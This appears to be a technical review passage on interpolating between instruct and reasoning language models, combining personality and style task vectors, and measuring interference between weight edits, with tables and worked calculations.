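Some developers release two versions of one language model. The instruct version answers directly, while the thinking version first writes a long reasoning trace, ends it with a special marker, and then answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues interpolated between such versions in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (2025). Below, α is the weight on the thinking or reasoning model.

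The main pair of models was the July 2025 instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The tests were AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and IFEval (instructions whose completion a program can check). Each accuracy below is an average over 64 replies per question for AIME and eight for the other tests.

| α | AIME replies with the closing marker | AIME: accuracy, tokens | GPQA: accuracy, tokens | IFEval: accuracy, tokens |
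|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6%, 15,097 | 41.3%, 570 | 83.5%, 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2%, 16,794 | 48.9%, 1,107 | 79.7%, 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8%, 12,448 | 61.3%, 5,634 | 70.2%, 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5%, 11,189 | 64.5%, 7,548 | 68.8%, 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0%, 12,681 | 66.2%, 8,769 | 85.9%, 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5%, 17,574 | 66.2%, 8,427 | 86.9%, 1,556 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4%, 22,813 | 65.8%, 9,114 | 86.6%, 2,091 |

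Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Below α = 0.4, the closing marker hardly ever appears, but the model becomes more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 64 attempts (90.0% at 0.4, versus 76.7% for the instruct model). Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from rare to appearing in every reply, and AIME accuracy rises by 15 points. Above 0.6, AIME replies keep getting longer, while accuracy levels off by α = 0.8.

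The stages changed at 0.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, and at 0.4 and 0.8 between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) also found abrupt changes between direct and thinking models, and that mixtures often gave more accurate and shorter answers than the thinking model. Mixing a reasoning model with one specialised in safety, medicine or finance may be harder, since *ReasonAny* (2026) reports that performance collapses when existing methods merge such models.

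The three stages fit some measures better than others. On GPQA, the model had gained 20 of the eventual 24.5 points by α = 0.4, when only 4% of replies contained the marker. AIME replies were shortest at the midpoint. On IFEval, both parents do well, but accuracy at the midpoint was about 15 points below either of them, a clear barrier in behaviour.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop on IFEval to instructions that limit the length of the reply. One of their examples suggests another cause. When asked to pick one of three phrases, the model with α = 0.4 wrote a trace much like the thinking model's but closed it with a different special token. If reasoning is measured by counting closing markers, this reply is recorded as having none. A checking program may also treat the whole trace as part of the answer and mark the answer wrong. Some of the apparent jump in reasoning is therefore probably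 an increase in how often the model uses the marker being counted.

### Which parts of the network matter

To locate the change, Wu and colleagues interpolated only some of the 36 layers, with α = 0.8, and kept the instruct model's weights in the others.

| Interpolated layers | AIME accuracy | Tokens | Replies with the closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0% |
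| First third | 42.5% | 32,151 | 0% |
| Middle third | 54.7% | 20,679 | 10.6% |
| Last third | 51.4% | 14,987 | 31.2% |
| First two thirds | 59.1% | 18,044 | 48.1% |
| Last two thirds | 69.5% | 13,159 | 100% |
| All | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% |

Their figures for the middle and last thirds contradict their claim that no single third produces any thinking behaviour. They also conclude that the reasoning pattern lies mostly in the middle and later layers. This fits the marker results better than the accuracy results, because adding the first third to the other two raises accuracy by another 11 points.

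The middle third alone produces the marker in 10.6% of replies, the last third alone in 31.2%, and the two together in all of them. This could happen even if their effects on the features simply add. Suppose the model uses the marker when a score is above zero, the score starts at −2, and each third adds 1.5. Either third alone leaves the score at −0.5, but both together raise it to +1.

In a separate test at α = 0.8, they left one type of module at its instruct weights throughout the network. When they did this to the feed-forward modules, only 0.7% of replies had the marker. When they did it to the attention modules, 99.9% of replies still had the marker, but AIME accuracy fell to 71.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward modules make the model think in steps and attention modules provide the knowledge to do so correctly. A simpler possibility is that leaving out the feed-forward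 modules has a larger effect on the marker because they contain most of each layer's weights, so more of the edit is removed.

The partner model matters too. Replacing the instruct model with the pretrained base, again at α = 0.8, lowered AIME accuracy from 80.5% to 67.7%, although the mixture still solved 93.3% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. Long reasoning alone was evidently not enough to make the answers reliable.

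### How near-linear features can produce a jump

Even if the logits change linearly, the choice to reason can switch as suddenly as the choice between answering and refusing in the earlier example. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply, one that begins a reasoning trace and one that begins a direct answer. Let the logit gap be the reasoning token's logit minus the other's. If the gap is −2 in the instruct model and +2 in the thinking model, and the logits mix linearly, then

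gap(α) = −2 + 4α.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the higher logit, so its choice flips at α = 0.5. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually after some adjustments. Wu and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. They then kept only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

| α | Logit gap | Greedy choice | Chance of reasoning, plain sampling | Chance of reasoning, adjusted sampling |
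|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | answer | 12% | 0% |
| 0.25 | −1 | answer | 27% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | +1 | reason | 73% | 84% |
| 1 | +2 | reason | 88% | 100% |

The observed switch on AIME, from 1.4% at α = 0.4 to 100% at 0.6, is sharper than this, which a wider gap between the endpoints would explain. If the gap runs from −14 to +14, which is plausible for a token that one model always uses and the other never does, adjusted sampling can produce either option only between about α = 0.44 and 0.56. The features can therefore move at a constant rate along the whole line while almost all the visible change happens in about an eighth of it.

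The crossing point also depends on the question. At α = 0.6, Qwen3-30B-A3B used the closing marker in 48% of its replies on AIME, 74% on IFEval and 90% on GPQA. A benchmark score averages over questions with different crossing points, so it can rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly on each question.

An early choice then affects everything that follows, because the model reads its own output before choosing the next token. The most likely continuation is more reasoning after "Okay, let's see" and a solution after "To determine the number". *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (Feng, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found direct evidence of this in reasoning models that had stopped reasoning after further training. These models closed the reasoning trace immediately and did not return to reasoning later, so the first few tokens were enough to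 tell whether a model would reason.

A linear change in logits can also change length disproportionately. Suppose that after each paragraph the model either continues its trace or closes it, and the logit for continuing exceeds the logit for closing by g. The probability of closing is 1/(1 + eᵍ), so the expected number of paragraphs is 1 + eᵍ. As g rises from 1 to 2 to 3, the expected length rises from 3.7 to 8.4 to 21 paragraphs.

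It is less certain that the logits of these models mix linearly. Wu and colleagues measured a relative difference of 0.027 between the instruct and thinking weights, compared with 0.056 and 0.064 between each model and the pretrained base. If this measure behaves like ordinary distance, the two task vectors are only about 25 degrees apart, so most of their curvature error should cancel during interpolation. Yang and colleagues found that the features of the Qwen3-4B pair change smoothly, but they measured only the main direction of variation, at a single token, on 50 problems. Features that change linearly are enough to explain a jump, but nonlinear change in the features could also contribute to it.

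### Restoring lost reasoning

Feng and colleagues used the threshold deliberately. They fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion weights on Rust programming or text summarisation, using example answers without reasoning traces. The share of replies with reasoning fell to an average of 49% on Rust and 34% on summaries. They then mixed each fine-tuned model with its original, using as much of the fine-tuned model as possible while still getting reasoning on every calibration example.

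The mixtures reasoned in 99.7% of test replies on both tasks. They scored 5.6 points higher than the original models on Rust and 2.6 points higher on summaries, with little loss on unrelated tests. The reasoning rate usually fell quickly once the weight on the fine-tuned model passed a threshold, which differed between models. Performance on unrelated tests fell much more gradually, by about 0.9 points for every 10-point drop in the reasoning rate.

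Feng and colleagues also forced the fine-tuned models to write something before closing the reasoning trace. Scores on unrelated tests still stayed below the original model's in all six cases, so fine-tuning had changed the weights in ways that made the reasoning worse, in addition to changing the opening tokens that determine whether the model reasons. For OpenThinker 7B, fine-tuned on summaries, scores rose from 20.0 to 30.4 with forcing and to 45.0 with mixing, compared with 46.9 for the original model.

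*The Thinking Spectrum* suggests that interpolation works because it approximates intermediate points on a training run from the direct model to the thinking one. Feng and colleagues' results count against this idea, at least for their kind of fine-tuning. In all six comparisons, stopping training just before reasoning disappeared gave lower scores on the target task than interpolation did. On Rust, for instance, Qwen R1-D scored 28.9 when training stopped early and 41.6 with interpolation.

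### Choosing the mixture for each question

A fixed α uses the same mixture for easy and hard questions. In 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced DAMI, which chooses α for each question and builds the corresponding mixture before answering. They offer two ways to choose α.

The preference version trains a small network to score possible values of α for a question. In its training data, the more accurate value wins, and if two are about equally accurate, the one with shorter replies wins. The confidence version needs no training. It asks both models for an immediate answer and calculates their confidences, c1 and c2, from the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Then

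S = 1 − (c1 + c2)/2 + |c1 − c2|, and α = 1/(1 + e^(−(S − 0.3)/0.3)).

If both models are 95% confident on a question, S is 0.05 and α is 0.30. If one is 50% confident and the other 90%, S is 0.70 and α is 0.79. On the Qwen3-4B pair, fixed mixtures produced no extended reasoning at 0.3 and nearly always produced it at 0.7, so α is below the transition to extended reasoning for the first question and above it for the second.

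| Method, Qwen3-4B pair | Average accuracy, five mathematics tests | Tokens, relative to the thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking model | 88.2% | 100% |
| Each question sent to one of the two original models | 88.2% | 81% |
| Fixed α = 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% |
| DAMI, preference version | 91.6% | 71% |
| DAMI, confidence version | 90.7% | 60% |

Much of the benefit comes from mixing the models, even when α is fixed. The preference version beats the fixed mixture by 1.7 points, and nearly all of that comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Token use is stronger evidence for adjusting α, because the confidence version used fewer tokens than the fixed mixture on four of the five tests and only about 2% more on the fifth, AIME 2025. On a second pair, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the preference version averaged 69.6% and the fixed mixture 66.2%.

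Building a mixture took about 5.3 seconds when the computer had to load the models first, and under a second when both were already in GPU memory. Shorter replies saved much more time than this. But questions with different values of α need different weights, which makes it harder to batch them together.

### Training data of graded length

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, used interpolated models as teachers. Small models often learn less from a reasoning model's long traces than from short worked solutions, so they interpolated between QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to get something in between. They then trained two 3B models on the teachers' solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the teachers' results on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark and the students' average accuracy over seven tests.

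| α | Teacher accuracy | Teacher tokens | Qwen2.5-3B student | Llama-3.2-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 3,133 | 32.3% | 27.7% |
| 0.8 | 92.9% | 2,141 | 35.6% | 29.9% |
| 0.6 | 91.5% | 1,192 | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 612 | 39.1% | 32.7% |
| 0.2 | 85.3% | 575 | 39.2% | 32.5% |
| 0 | 84.5% | 516 | 37.8% | 30.7% |

The teachers' solutions roughly halved in length between α = 0.8 and 0.6, and again between 0.6 and 0.4, but changed little below that. On a problem about bacteria that double every three minutes, teachers with α of 0.6 or more began "Okay, let's see", while those with 0.4 or 0.2 began "To determine the number". Solution length therefore varied mainly among the teachers that wrote in the reasoning style (α of 0.6 or more), whereas the best single teacher for each student wrote in the concise style (α of 0.4 or less).

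For their full method, Lan and colleagues collected correct solutions from several teachers and chose one per problem for each student. Their score favours solutions whose surprising steps are still fairly likely under the student model. This raised the averages to 40.2% for Qwen and 32.9% for Llama, gains of 1.0 and 0.2 points over the best single teacher. They capped replies at 8,192 tokens in data generation and testing, which may have disadvantaged the students trained on the longest traces.

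## Combining five personality edits in one model

To adjust several aspects of a model's behaviour independently, one can add several task vectors to the same base. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tried this in *Personality Vector* with the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each edit worked well alone, but combining all five gave much weaker control. The experiment doesn't show how much of that loss came from interference.

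### Ten vectors from one dataset

For each trait, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show a high level and another to show a low level, then subtracted the original weights from each. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both base models (θ0) had already been post-trained. The results below are for Llama unless stated otherwise.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the 100,000 short dialogues used as training examples in *BIG5-CHAT*. They fine-tuned a model for each trait on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' trait scores. To generate a reply, they multiplied the trait model's logits by a scaling factor and added them to those of an ordinary language model. For each of 10,000 social situations, they produced one reply high in each trait and one low in it. All ten personality vectors therefore come from the same situations and chat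 format.

Sun and colleagues scored personality in two ways. In the interview, the model answered the 44 items of a standard questionnaire in its own words, and GPT-4o rated each trait from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 replies, these ratings correlated at 0.92 with human ratings. For the second score, the model introduced itself in 300 words, and a word-counting program measured five features per trait, such as polite or sad words.

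The word score may be a poor measure because the published formula averages the five features without reversing the sign of any. The features for agreeableness include both negative emotion and politeness, so parts of the score cancel unless Sun and colleagues reversed some features in practice.

### One edit at a time

The interview scores at full strength were as follows:

| Trait | Base | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
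|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Adding a vector always moved its trait in the intended direction. Sun and colleagues varied each of the ten vectors' strength from 0.1 to 2.0 in 20 steps. Strength and trait score had a correlation above 0.9, and the effect continued past strength 1. At strength 2, the model with low agreeableness wrote "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game". Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, stayed about the same throughout.

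A score can have a correlation above 0.9 with strength without changing in proportion to it. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. If it reached those extremes at strength 2, the scores at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 were 1.1, 1.33, 4.24, 4.69 and 4.9, where negative strengths refer to the low vector. These five points have a correlation of 0.92, although doubling the strength from 1 to 2 in both directions widened the range by only 0.44. Part of this levelling off is unavoidable because the scale ends at 1 and 5.

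### Subtracting a trait

If the features and scores both changed linearly, subtracting a vector would reverse its effect. Subtracting the "high" vectors lowered all five scores, by 1.44 points on average. But subtracting the "low" vectors also lowered all five, by 0.55 on average, although Sun and colleagues write that it raised them. For extraversion, adding the "low" vector lowered the score from 2.80 to 1.95, so subtracting it would have raised the score to 3.65 if the effect had reversed exactly, but the actual score was 2.75.

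Subtracting "low" always left a higher score than subtracting "high", so the vectors contain some information about direction. But subtraction lowered the score by about 1.0 on average across both directions, and the vector's direction shifted the result by only 0.45 either way.

The common drop may come from disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which appeared in replies after subtraction even though the prompt asked the model to imagine being a real person. GPT-4o's instructions defined a score of 1 as complete absence of the trait, so such a reply would tend to score low on any trait. Fine-tuning on chat probably taught all ten models to answer as a person would, and subtracting any of their vectors weakens this tendency.

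The weights show the same overlap. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 among the ten vectors, whereas Ilharco and colleagues found vectors for different image tasks to be nearly orthogonal. If all the vectors had length 1 and every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.3, each vector would be the sum of a common part of length 0.55 and a unique part of length 0.84.

Personality directions in activation space seem to overlap less. Both *PERSONA* and *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) report nearly orthogonal directions for different traits. *PERSONA* finds them by contrasting activations, which tends to cancel whatever the contrasted texts share.

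An edit may change traits other than its target even when the edit directions are nearly orthogonal. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) found that trait scores changed almost linearly with the strength of an activation edit. But several traits changed together, in patterns that differed from the predictions of one common theory of human personality. Sun and colleagues report single-edit scores only for the trait each vector targets, so it is unknown how much each edit changes the other traits in their models.

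### Five edits at once

To combine the edits, Sun and colleagues chose either the high or the low vector for each trait, which gives 32 personalities. They added all five vectors at the same strength, which was 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and so produced 128 models. Besides plain addition, they tried two methods that change the task vectors first:

- DARE (drop and rescale) sets a random share p of each vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. Sun and colleagues used p = 0.5, so half the weight changes vanished and the other half doubled.
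- TIES drops each vector's smallest entries. Where the vectors disagree about whether to raise or lower a weight, it picks one sign and merges only the changes that have it.

They compared these with prompting and with NPTI, a method that amplifies or suppresses individual neurons linked to a trait. The prompts described a personality with adjectives, modified by "very", "a bit" or nothing. The table gives the correlation between intended and measured trait levels, averaged over the five traits:

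| Method | Llama, interview | Llama, word use | Qwen, interview | Qwen, word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |
| NPTI | 0.429 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.231 |
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |

Prompting gave the best control in the interviews, but addition with DARE did slightly better for word use on Llama. The interview comparison is somewhat biased toward prompting, because even the weakest prompt names the trait, while an edit at strength 0.1 hardly changes the model.

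Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation, from above 0.9 for single edits to 0.575 for five combined, to interference between overlapping vectors. But the single edits went up to strength 2.0, and the combined ones only to 0.4. A narrower range of strengths lowers the correlation even without interference, because the same random variation in the scores is larger relative to the changes the edits cause.

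A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each score is a constant times the strength, plus random noise of a fixed size. Counting low vectors as negative, the strengths have a standard deviation of 1.20 in the single-edit test and 0.27 in the combined test. A correlation of 0.95 over the wide range would then fall to 0.57 over the narrow one, almost exactly what Sun and colleagues measured. The real effect is probably smaller, because the scores level off at high strengths and therefore change faster near zero than in this linear model.

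Spillover also lowers the correlation, even when the effects of all edits add exactly. If each edit changes every other trait by a fraction s of its effect on its own, the four other edits act as noise. Across the 32 combinations, a perfect correlation falls to

1/√(1 + 4s²),

which is 0.86 for s = 0.3.

The result therefore doesn't measure interference. A fairer comparison would use the correlation for single edits at strengths of 0.1 to 0.4, which Sun and colleagues don't report. The low strengths also favour the combined models in one respect, since small edits can look more additive just by staying close to the base, according to *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026).

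### Why might random dropping help?

DARE raised the average correlation in all four columns, both with plain addition and with TIES. Sun and colleagues say that it reduces interference by reducing the overlap between vectors. But DARE drops half the entries at random and doubles the rest, so each weight change stays the same on average. The expected inner product of two vectors also stays the same, and their cosine halves only because dropping and doubling entries makes both vectors longer. In a network that was linear in its weights, DARE would only add noise to the output, so its benefit must come from something other than this linear effect.

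Tuning may account for some of the gain, because Sun and colleagues chose the drop rate from five values by the correlation it produced. Rounding may also contribute. They trained in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. If they also stored the merged models in it, rounding would erase many small weight changes. For example, a change equal to the smallest step between neighbouring values rounds to zero when multiplied by 0.4, but rounds to a full step if DARE doubles it first. Repeating the experiment in a more precise format would test this.

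### The limit on total strength

Instruction following got worse when the strengths of the five edits summed to more than 2.0. Sun and colleagues tested combined models only up to a strength of 0.5 per edit, so the evidence for this limit comes from a single setting, with all five edits at 0.5 for a sum of 2.5.

The limit is consistent with the earlier condition that k edits at strength λ can be combined if the model behaves linearly out to kλ along each edit. Five edits at 0.4 give a kλ of 2.0, as far as the single edits went without harming instruction following. Five at 0.5 give 2.5, but nobody tested a single edit at that strength, so there is no evidence that the model stops behaving linearly there. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary.

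The vectors' common component may explain a limit on the sum more simply. Adding five vectors at strength λ adds their common component at strength 5λ, whichever traits are high or low. With the lengths assumed above, five edits at 0.4 move the weights by 1.10 in the common direction but by only 0.33 in the direction specific to each trait. At 0.5, the movement in the common direction is larger than in any of the single edits. If too much of the common component harms instruction following, the damage would depend on the total strength even if the edits did not interact.

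Distance from the base explains the drop less well. Under the same assumptions, the model with five edits, each at strength 0.5, is 1.66 vector lengths from the base, closer than a model with a single edit at strength 2.0.

### Transfer to other models

Sun and colleagues also added single personality vectors to models that other training had already changed. All of these models derive from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If φ is such a model's difference from the base, the merged model is

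θ0 + 0.6φ + 1.4τ,

where τ is the personality vector. These tests therefore combine two edits with a total strength of 2.0.

Role-playing models took on the new traits while staying in character. Adding the high-extraversion vector to a model trained to play Beethoven raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. Before the edit, the model said it had been shy and isolated as a child; afterward, it replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy."

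The vectors came from English dialogues but also worked in a Korean and a Chinese model. In each language, nine of the ten vectors moved their trait in the intended direction. The exceptions were the high-conscientiousness vector in Korean, which lowered the conscientiousness score from 4.00 to 3.38, and the low-neuroticism vector in Chinese, which raised the neuroticism score from 1.43 to 2.00.

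In a model that describes images, they changed only the language part. They showed it photographs liked by people with extreme trait scores and asked how each scene made it feel. Ten human judges compared answers from models high and low in a trait, and generally found the answer more favourable when the model's personality matched that of the people who liked the photograph. Performance on a test of image understanding fell slightly.

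The edits appeared to have little effect on how the model processed unrelated inputs, as weight disentanglement requires. On school mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the hidden features of the base and fine-tuned models. On personality questions, the features diverged in the deeper layers. However, the researchers measured similarity with cosine similarity, which can miss changes that affect the output.

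### Subtracting one style from its opposite

A way to remove the common part is to fine-tune two models on opposite behaviours and take the difference between them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, did this for writing style. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same instructions with contrasting answers, for example concise and verbose, and defined the style vector as

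σ = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋.

Anything both runs learned equally, such as how to hold a conversation, cancels out in the subtraction. Sun and colleagues had the vectors to do this subtraction for personality, but used each one separately. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* later applied the same kind of difference to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Wang and colleagues varied the strength from −0.5 to 1.5, where 0 and 1 are the two fine-tuned models. They compared mixing weights with two methods that run both models. One averages the models' hidden features at every layer and feeds the result to the next layer of each. The other averages only their final probabilities. Taking the square root of the mean squared errors they report gives the typical departure from a straight line, as a share of the difference between the two fine-tuned models:

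| Style | Weights mixed | Hidden features mixed | Probabilities mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.6% | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| Difficulty of vocabulary | 3.9% | 3.3% | 11.4% |
| Sentence complexity | 3.6% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Sentiment | 12.2% | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| Politeness | 12.6% | 10.7% | 18.0% |

These styles change much more steadily than the switch between direct answers and long reasoning. For all five styles, the response curves for mixing weights and mixing features have slopes that differ by less than 2%. We would expect this if each layer's output were nearly linear in its own weights, but it doesn't directly test cross-task linearity (CTL), which compares the merged network's features with those each model computes alone.

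Prompting did much worse in Wang and colleagues' experiments than in Sun and colleagues'. When Wang and colleagues asked an instruct model for a given intensity of each style, the typical error was between 47% and 91% of the full range for every style except sentiment. Their prompts had to convey a numerical intensity to a model with 3 billion weights, and they measured the text itself. A personality prompt, by contrast, names the trait that the interview questions cover. Better-tuned edits can also beat prompts on personality. Blas and colleagues found that activation edits outperformed an established prompting method in open-ended answers for 11 of 14 language models.

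Wang and colleagues then added two style vectors at a time to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each style measure, plotted against the two strengths, lay close to a plane, as expected if the effects add. The main plots show the six pairs of styles with the least spillover, and an appendix shows the other four, where changing one style shifted the other more clearly. They combined at most two styles, so this is an easier test than merging five personality vectors.

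Some of the spillover comes from the training data. The model trained to be rude also wrote more negative text than the polite one, and the gap was about half as large as the gap between the models trained directly for negative and positive sentiment. The rude examples written by GPT-4o-mini had the same bias, so the model had learned it before the weights were merged.

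## Measuring interference between two task vectors

Measuring interference between two edits requires comparing four models: the base model, the two models with one edit each, and the model with both edits at the same strengths. Sun and colleagues did not report this comparison for their personality edits. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (August 2026), Zhu, Li and Cai made it for pairs of edits such as code and safety, and found that the amount of interference depends on both the pair and the prompt.

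### From four models to one ratio

For task vectors τa and τb, Zhu, Li and Cai built the models θ0 + ατa + βτb, varying α and β independently from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. This gives a 7 by 7 grid with the base in one corner, the single edits along the two edges that meet there, and 36 mixtures in the remaining cells. For each prompt and model, they recorded the logits z for the first token of the reply.

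If the edits did not interact, each would change the logits by the same amount whether or not the other was present. The mixture's logits would then be

z_add(α, β) = z(α, 0) + z(0, β) − z(0, 0).

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so each token's predicted probability is proportional to

p(α, 0) · p(0, β) / p(0, 0).

They compared the mixture's actual probabilities with this prediction by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For distributions p and q with average m,

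JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m).

The interaction ratio R is the mean divergence between the mixture and the additive prediction, divided by the mean divergence between the mixture and the base. Both means cover all prompts and all 36 mixtures. Averaging before dividing prevents prompts on which the edits change almost nothing from dominating R.

### An example with three words

Suppose a model can begin its reply only with "def" (the start of a Python function), "The" or "Sorry":

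| Model | def | The | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Code edit alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safety edit alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Additive prediction for both | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Both edits, actual | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The prediction for "Sorry" is 0.10 · 0.40 / 0.25 = 0.16. The three predicted values happen to sum to 1; if they didn't, we would divide each by their sum. The actual model produces "Sorry" more often than predicted.

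For the denominator of R, the average of the actual and base distributions is (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), and the "Sorry" terms vanish because both models give it 0.25. The divergence is

½[0.70 ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.15)] + ½[0.50 ln(0.50/0.60) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.15)] = 0.0448.

The same calculation for the actual and predicted distributions gives 0.0069, so R = 0.0069/0.0448 ≈ 15%.

This percentage understates the interaction, because small divergences grow with the square of the difference in logits. The square root of R better reflects relative size. Here it is 39%, so the unpredicted part of the change in logits is roughly two-fifths as large as the whole change.

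### Which nonlinearity counts

R excludes each edit's own nonlinearity, because the prediction at each strength uses the measured effect of each edit alone. The prediction can be wrong only if the safety edit changes the code edit's effect. For logits that are quadratic in the weights, the remaining error is the second-order interaction term derived earlier, αβτaᵀHτb.

R still depends on how strong the edits are. In the quadratic case, scaling both strengths by the same factor scales the numerator by the fourth power of that factor and the denominator by its square, so halving both strengths cuts R to about a quarter. Short task vectors would therefore seem to combine well just because they are short. To prevent this, Zhu, Li and Cai rescaled the task vectors in each comparison to the same length. The grid average also understates the interference in a full-strength sum. If the two edits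 have equal and unrelated effects, R at α = β = 1 is about 1.6 times the average.

### How much different pairs interfere

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 3,000 examples per task. The four original tasks were school mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses. Each edit was trained three times with different random seeds, mostly with LoRA, a method that freezes the base weights and learns a low-rank change to each matrix. There were 60 test prompts of each type.

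On code prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave these results:

| Combined with a code edit | R | Square root of R |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | 0.4% | 6% |
| Mathematics edit | 2.5% | 16% |
| Safety edit | 8.5% | 29% |
| Code edit from another seed | 9.3% | 30% |

Zhu, Li and Cai had expected two runs of one task to interfere very little. They suggest that adding a second version of an edit doubles it, so R reflects the edit's own curvature after all. They also say the table shows that more closely related tasks interfere more. But they don't measure relatedness independently, and it isn't obvious that code has more in common with safety than with mathematics.

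Their main comparison subtracts R for code with mathematics from R for code with safety. Both pairs contain the same code edit, so the difference depends on its partner. The table gives this difference in percentage points:

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 0.5B, all weights trained | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
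| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | – | – |

For the 1.5B model, the 95% interval is 4.1 to 7.9 points on code prompts and −0.8 to 0.9 on mathematics prompts. The mathematics result is near zero even though the safety pair's interaction was 2.4 times as large as the mathematics pair's, because the safety pair also moved the output 2.3 times as far from the base. The ratio of interaction to movement was therefore about the same for both pairs. On code prompts, the safety pair's interaction was 4.7 times as large, but its movement was only 1.4 times as large.

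Interference was no smaller in the 7B model than in the 1.5B model. Since R cannot be negative, a difference of 9.5 points means R for code with safety was at least 9.5% on code prompts in the 7B model, compared with 8.5% in the 1.5B model. This goes against the hope, based on the CLIP results of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, that larger models generally behave more linearly. The difference also persisted when every weight was trained, so LoRA did not cause it.

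### Predicting pairs in advance

Zhu, Li and Cai tested whether interference is predictable by adding two tasks, summarising news and translating English into French. Before training on these tasks, they predicted that both would interfere strongly with the safety and instruction edits, moderately with the code edit, and weakly with the mathematics edit.

Averaged over six types of prompt, R ranged from 9.4% to 16.6% for the four pairs in the "strong" group, and was 6.1% and 8.5% for the two in the "weak" group. Every strong pair therefore had a higher R than both weak pairs, as predicted. These eight comparisons are not independent, because they involve only six pairs, which share trained edits. Of the 12 ways to assign the same predictions to the four original tasks, only the actual one gets all eight comparisons right, so a random assignment would do so with probability 1/12, or 8.3%.

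The finer predictions were less accurate. Pairs in the strong group exceeded those in the moderate group in five of eight comparisons. When the researchers examined each prompt type separately, all eight strong-versus-weak predictions held on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but only four held on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

### One set of prompts in three formats

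The most striking result comes from changing only the text around a prompt. Zhu, Li and Cai took 60 programming problems from public benchmarks and gave them to the 1.5B models in three formats:

| Format | Safety pair minus mathematics pair | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 6.9 points | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Instruction template used in fine-tuning | 0.3 points | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Qwen's chat template, not used in fine-tuning | 12.5 points | 7.7 to 20.9 |

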